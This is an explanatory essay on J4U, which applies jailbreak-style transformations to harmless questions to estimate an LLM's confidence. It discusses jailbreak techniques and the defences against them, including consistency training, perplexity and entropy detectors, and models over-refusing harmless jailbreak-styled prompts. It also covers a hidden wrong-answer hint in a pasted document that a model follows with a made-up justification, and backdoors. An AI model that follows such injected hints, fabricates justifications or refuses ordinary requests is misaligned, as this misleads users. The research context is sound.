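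### Choosing between them

All of these methods work with text alone. The figures in the table come from different models and questions, so they show what kind of evidence exists but can't be used to rank the methods.

| | Requests per question | What changes | Best evidence of a gain | Risk to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase sampling | About 20 for ten answers | Wording of the question | AUROC up by 0.04 to 0.05 on Llama 2-Chat | High if rewriting damages the question |
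| J4U | 10 | Format of the question | ECE down by about 0.07 on average with the two stronger transformations | Moderate: 3 to 7 points lower on SuperGPQA with those two |
| Verbalised sampling | 1, or 5 for better results | Form of the answer | AUROC up by 0.05 and ECE down by 0.09 with one response | Low |
| Answer presented as the user's | 2 | Apparent author of the answer | ECE down by 0.18 on MMLU with percentages | None |

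The count for paraphrase sampling assumes a separate request for each rewrite. Asking for all ten rewrites in one request would reduce the total to 11.

Verbalised sampling is a good first choice for someone using a closed model. It costs the least, and a benchmark of several current models supports it on both AUROC and ECE. Nobody appears to have combined it with J4U, although a user could easily ask for a list of answers to each transformed question.

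A direct test of the jailbreak element would compare J4U with paraphrasing on the same questions, with the same number of answers for each method, using both an aligned model and its base model. If J4U raised AUROC more than paraphrasing did on the aligned model, and neither helped the base model, that would be a good reason to prefer jailbreak-style prompts. Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat would be an obvious pair to start with, because paraphrasing results already exist for them.

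## The conflict with jailbreak defence

J4U relies on the kind of prompt that developers want their models to resist. If developers get better at training models to ignore such prompts, J4U's confidence estimates will become more like those from repeated sampling, and users may not notice.

### The same prompts for a different purpose

A jailbreak and a J4U measurement can use exactly the same transformation, but they differ in the request and in how the reply is used. An attacker asks for something harmful and wants the text of the answer, while a J4U user might ask which country has the longest coastline and check how often the answers agree.

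Biéchy and colleagues defend their work by pointing out that they applied the transformations only to harmless questions. They also write that they neither propose new jailbreaks nor make existing ones better at producing harmful content. This defence seems fair, because ASCII art and splitting come from earlier jailbreak papers and the random suffix is weaker than the attack it simplifies. The appendix prints the full prompts for the gender-guessing task, but an attacker would learn little from them that isn't already in the earlier papers.

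Publication could still have two side effects. First, attackers would be harder to pick out if J4U became popular. A provider now has good reason to suspect a customer who sends many random versions of a disguised question, but honest customers using J4U would do this too. Second, Biéchy and colleagues suspect that stronger jailbreaks improve calibration more, so later researchers who tried to improve J4U on that basis would be looking for stronger jailbreaks, whatever their purpose. They could reduce this risk by choosing transformations for their AUROC on harmless questions, without testing whether the transformations get past refusals.

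### Do the smaller gains come from better defences?

Biéchy and colleagues suggest that J4U helped gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5.6 Luna less than the other two models because they may be more robust to jailbreaks. This is a hypothesis, because the researchers didn't measure how well any of the four models resists jailbreaks.

Their data fit the hypothesis only partly. A model that ignored the transformations should give about the same spread of answers as before. But with ASCII art, the entropy of Luna's answers rose by 0.11 on average, about as much as DeepSeek-R1-32B's and more than gpt-oss-20b's (0.07). Luna's answers did change, but this didn't improve its calibration much.

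Safety training could also teach a model to recognise a harmful request in any format while leaving its answers to oddly formatted exam questions as varied as before. J4U would then still work. It would be much less likely to work if developers trained models to respond to every version of a prompt in the same way.

### Training models to ignore the format

Some researchers are already working on this, under the name *consistency training*. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) pair each plain prompt with a version wrapped in text that should make no difference. They then fine-tune the model to answer the wrapped prompt with its own response to the plain one. In a second version, they train the model to match its internal activations on the plain prompt instead of its words.

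Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, use a frozen copy of the model as a teacher:

1. The model being trained answers the altered prompt.
2. The teacher, which sees only the plain prompt, calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer.
3. Training reduces the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

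If x is the plain question and j(x) the altered one, perfect training would give

π(· | j(x)) = π_teacher(· | x)

In J4U, a relaxation operator makes the altered prompt behave like a higher β. Consistency training counteracts this by keeping β where it was. Ten transformed questions would then produce the same distribution of answers as ten plain ones, so J4U would give the same information as repeated sampling but use more compute.

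Neither group tested this. To defend against jailbreaks, they trained only on harmful requests, so they did not directly teach the models to ignore the format of an ordinary question. The nearest evidence comes from their work on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Han and colleagues took harmless exam questions from MMLU and added a statement in favour of a wrong answer. Training cut the rate at which models chose that answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, averaged over three models including gpt-oss-20b. The test used new questions in the same format as the training. It is unknown whether the effect would extend to something as different as a word drawn in keyboard characters.

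Consistency training may also make a model's answers less varied in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less varied refusals after the first kind of training than after the second. Irpan and colleagues suspect that training on specific responses lowers the entropy of the output, but they didn't measure this. Running J4U on gpt-oss-20b before and after consistency training would show how much of the uncertainty signal disappears.

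### Is there always another prompt?

Biéchy and colleagues accept that providers will try to block jailbreaks and that particular transformations may stop working. They reply that J4U worked with several kinds of jailbreak, that researchers keep finding new ones, and that current defences are still weak. They also cite a 2024 paper in which Yotam Wolf and colleagues prove that if a model gives a forbidden behaviour any probability above zero, some prompt will bring it out.

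The theorem doesn't help J4U much, because it is about making one behaviour likely. An instruction to answer B can make B almost certain, but the result doesn't show how plausible B was to the model beforehand. J4U needs a single transformation that loosens the model's answers by a similar amount on every question, and a model could be vulnerable to many prompts without any of them doing this.

The user also has to find the prompt. Each time a transformation stops working, the user needs questions with known answers to choose a replacement, and J4U was supposed to remove the need for such questions.

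Even a transformation that keeps working may not keep giving the same confidence. In the first example from the theory section, the model is right 60% of the time, and relaxing it to β = 1 gives a confidence of 0.73. If the provider improves its defences and the same prompt now relaxes the model only to β = 0.5, the confidence rises to 0.88. The model's knowledge hasn't changed, but a user who trusts answers above 0.8 would now accept every answer in this example.

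A user can at least watch for this by running plain and transformed versions of a fixed set of questions every week and comparing the entropy of the answers. If the gap between the two versions shrinks, the transformation is probably losing its effect. This check works without known answers, but it doesn't show how to correct the new readings.

The other part of the reply is that J4U works across kinds of jailbreak. The evidence for this comes from three transformations, and one of them, the suffix, had little effect.

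### Filters on the way in

A provider can also block a prompt before the model answers it. One common filter measures perplexity, which is how improbable text is according to a language model, and rejects prompts that score too high. Random strings of characters and drawings made of symbols are both very improbable text, so the filter may reject a prompt that contains either one, even if the question is a harmless one about coastlines.

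A defence that paraphrases prompts before the model reads them is harder for the user to notice than a filter that rejects requests. Paraphrasing would remove a random suffix and could rejoin a split question. The user would then be doing paraphrase sampling without knowing it, and the rewording could change the question's meaning.

### Detectors that look for uncertainty

J4U tries to raise the entropy of a model's answers, and at least one proposed defence treats raised entropy as a sign of attack. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, describe a system called SENTRY that examines only the first ten tokens of a response. For each token it takes −ln p, which is large when the model thought the token unlikely. It weights these values by how much the meaning of the sentence would change without the token, and adds them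 up:

score = Σᵢ wᵢ · (−ln pᵢ), where the weights wᵢ add up to 1

SENTRY flags a response that contains no refusal phrase and scores above a threshold. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, typical scores were 0.15 for harmless prompts, 0.12 for plainly harmful prompts, which the model confidently refused, and 0.44 for harmful prompts written as jailbreaks.

The threshold is the 75th percentile of the scores for harmless prompts, so SENTRY flags about a quarter of harmless prompts by design. If each of ten J4U requests had the same 25% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, SENTRY would flag at least one of them 94% of the time. A provider would struggle to rely on this threshold alone. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, SENTRY would raise about 250 false alarms for each real attack, even if it caught every attack.

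It's less clear whether J4U prompts would score higher than ordinary questions. Rubenbauer and colleagues tested harmless, harmful and disguised harmful prompts, but no disguised harmless ones. They expect uncertainty to rise when a prompt pushes the model against its safety training. If it rises only then, a strangely formatted geography question might score no higher than a plain one, but if the format alone is enough to raise it, J4U prompts would constantly trigger the detector.

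SENTRY also measures a different kind of entropy. J4U measures the spread of final answers over many samples, while SENTRY scores the opening words of one response. In a reasoning model, those words are often a stock phrase. For a distilled DeepSeek model, the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores for disguised prompts were both 0.81, which suggests that nearly every response began the same way. Such a score provides little information about the answer that comes thousands of tokens later.

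Another defence, *LightDefense* by Yang, Peng and colleagues (2025), makes the opposite assumption and treats low uncertainty as the warning sign. They measured uncertainty with a version of Gao and colleagues' method, which compares answers to changed prompts, and found that it had a correlation of −0.86 with the harmfulness of the prompt. When uncertainty falls below a threshold, LightDefense raises the probability of words that begin a refusal.

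Yang and colleagues suggest that harmful prompts use specific, unambiguous language. A simpler explanation is that the model refuses every version of a harmful prompt, so its responses are similar. This defence would not interfere with J4U on questions where the answers vary, but could where they all agree. The defence was tested on only two older 7-billion-parameter models, and SENTRY was also tested only on small open models. No reliable rule yet links high or low entropy to attacks, so it's too early to say that this kind of detection will block J4U.

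### Refusing harmless questions

A more ordinary problem is that a model may refuse a harmless question because it looks like a jailbreak. How often this happens depends heavily on the training data. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 prompts and responses for safety training. It has four parts:

| | Plain form | Styled as a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50,050 | 82,728 |
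| Harmless | 50,050 | 78,706 |

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on general instructions plus different parts of this data. They then counted how often it refused 250 harmless prompts styled as jailbreaks and a separate set of plain prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless.

| Safety data added | Refused harmless prompts styled as jailbreaks | Refused plain harmless prompts |
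|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| Harmful, plain form only | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| Harmful, jailbreak style only | 54.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful, both forms | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| All four parts | 1.6% | 8.8% |

When every jailbreak-styled example in training was harmful, the model learned to refuse prompts in that style, even harmless ones. Adding harmless examples in the same style almost completely fixed this. The last column shows that the problem barely appeared on plain prompts, so a model could pass a standard over-refusal test and still refuse half of a J4U user's questions.

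More recent models can have the same problem. After the first kind of consistency training, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 75.5% of harmless prompts that look harmful. It answered 88.3% after the version that matches activations, but that version defended less well against jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding suitable harmless examples would solve the problem, as it did for WildJailbreak.

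Refusals would distort J4U's confidence estimates. If the model refuses four out of ten requests and answers A to the other six, the user can drop the refusals and report a confidence of 1.0, or count them as disagreement and report 0.6. Neither is a good estimate, because the refusals aren't evidence about whether A is right. The problem would probably be worst for subjects such as toxicology and microbiology, where even a plain exam question can sound alarming. Refusals don't seem to have been a serious problem in the J4U experiment, because the share of excluded answers, which would include refusals, was about the same with and without the transformations.

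Training on harmless jailbreak-styled prompts would keep the model from refusing J4U's prompts, but it could also weaken the uncertainty signal. A model that has seen tens of thousands of oddly presented harmless requests may get better at understanding them and answering as usual. WildJailbreak's harmless prompts mostly add role play and imaginary rules to requests, so training on them wouldn't necessarily help the model with split sentences or ASCII art.

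The provider's terms of use may also matter. A ban on producing harmful content wouldn't affect J4U, but a ban on trying to get around safeguards might, depending on whether it applies to the form of a prompt or only to its purpose. The ethics statement by Biéchy and colleagues doesn't address this, though they did get answers from Luna through OpenAI's batch interface. Measuring confidence on 1,000 questions takes 10,000 requests that look like jailbreaks, so anyone planning to send that many should first check the provider's current terms and any exemption for research.

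### Falsifying a model's confidence

Attackers can also target the confidence estimate itself, as in the studies of hostile prompts that Biéchy and colleagues cite. They may not need to change the answer. If a system sends low-confidence answers to a human for checking, an attacker can get a wrong answer past the check by making it look certain, or overload the checkers by making right answers look doubtful.

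J4U offers little protection against this, because its transformations keep the content of the prompt. In an example from Han and colleagues, a question about how inflation affects savings includes a line wrongly stating that the answer is C. A trained version of Qwen3-8B still followed the hint and made up a justification for it. Suppose a user's question includes a pasted document with a similar line hidden in it. Splitting would cut the line into pieces that the model would put back together, and ASCII art would usually leave it untouched. All ten transformed prompts would contain the same hint, and if the model followed it each time, J4U would report a confidence of 1.0 in the wrong answer.

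A *backdoor* is harder to find. It is a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A backdoor could make the model's answers more or less varied without changing the most common one, so ordinary accuracy tests would miss it even if they included the trigger. J4U might break up the trigger by chance, for example if ASCII art replaced the right word, but only in some of the ten prompts.

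### What providers could offer instead

Much of the conflict would disappear if providers gave customers a better way to measure a model's confidence. The simplest option is to return token probabilities. Rubenbauer and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface has offered them, although some closed models may still return only text.

For reasoning models, token probabilities are less useful than they sound. By the time the model writes its final answer, its reasoning has usually settled the matter. If t is a chain of reasoning, the probability of answer y is

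P(y) = Σ_t P(t) · P(y | t)

One response gives only P(y | t), the probability of the answer given the one reasoning chain that was sampled. Suppose seven chains out of ten lead to A and three lead to B, each with a final probability of 0.99. A single response would suggest near certainty, although the overall probability of A is about 0.7. The user still has to sample several times to estimate that probability, and the estimate still includes any overconfidence that came from alignment.

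A provider that has kept its reference model could do internally what J4U tries to do from outside. It could mix the two models' probabilities, as in decoding-time realignment, sample some answers, and return the aligned model's answer with a single confidence figure. The less-aligned text would stay on the provider's servers, which avoids the loss of safety that comes with releasing a merged model. This would need several extra generations per question, and questions with known answers for choosing the mixture, both of which the provider is well placed to supply.

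Another option is to change the training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually gives every wrong answer a reward of zero, so a model pays no extra penalty for making the same mistake every time. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, add a second reward based on agreement. The model answers each training question eight times, and answer j receives

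reward = Q + λ · [Q · a + (1 − Q) · (1 − a)]

Q is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a is the share of the other seven answers that agree with it. Right answers score higher when more of the others agree with them, and wrong answers score higher when fewer do. Suppose five of the eight answers are right and three are wrong. If the three wrong answers are the same, the bracket is 5/7 ≈ 0.71 for each of them. If they all differ from each other, it is 1.

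The user then needs no special prompt. Yu and colleagues measured confidence by sampling the plain question and converting the semantic entropy into a number between 0 and 1. These are averages over four sets of factual questions, three of which were not used in training:

| | ECE before | ECE, correctness reward only | ECE, both rewards | AUROC before | AUROC, correctness reward only | AUROC, both rewards |
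|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

The rise in AUROC is the important part, and nobody has yet shown one for J4U.

Llama's accuracy on the training dataset rose from 18.8% to 30.8% with the correctness reward alone, but only to 27.0% with both rewards. One possible reason for the smaller gain is that Yu and colleagues raise λ during training until the second reward carries more weight than the first. If one of eight answers is right and the other seven all differ from one another, the right answer earns 1 under the formula and each wrong one earns λ. Once λ is above 1, each wrong answer earns more than the right one, which could hold the model back on questions it is only starting to get right.

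Developers can also train a model to state its confidence in words or numbers and reward it when the statement matches its accuracy. Yu and colleagues found that a Llama model trained in this way could report quite different confidence in two responses that gave the same answer. They tested two such methods, and for all three models, both had a higher ECE and a lower AUROC than training on agreement, on average over the four datasets. The gap was smallest on Mistral, where one of the methods reached an ECE of 0.133 and an AUROC of 0.802. But with that method, the model's accuracy on one dataset, NQ-Open, fell from 42% before training to 19% after.

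All of these options depend on the provider, and training on agreement also needs a large supply of questions with known answers. J4U was designed for customers who get only text back, and they can't carry out any of these options themselves. J4U would be safer to use on an open model or a fixed version of a closed one, where the defences can't change between measurements.
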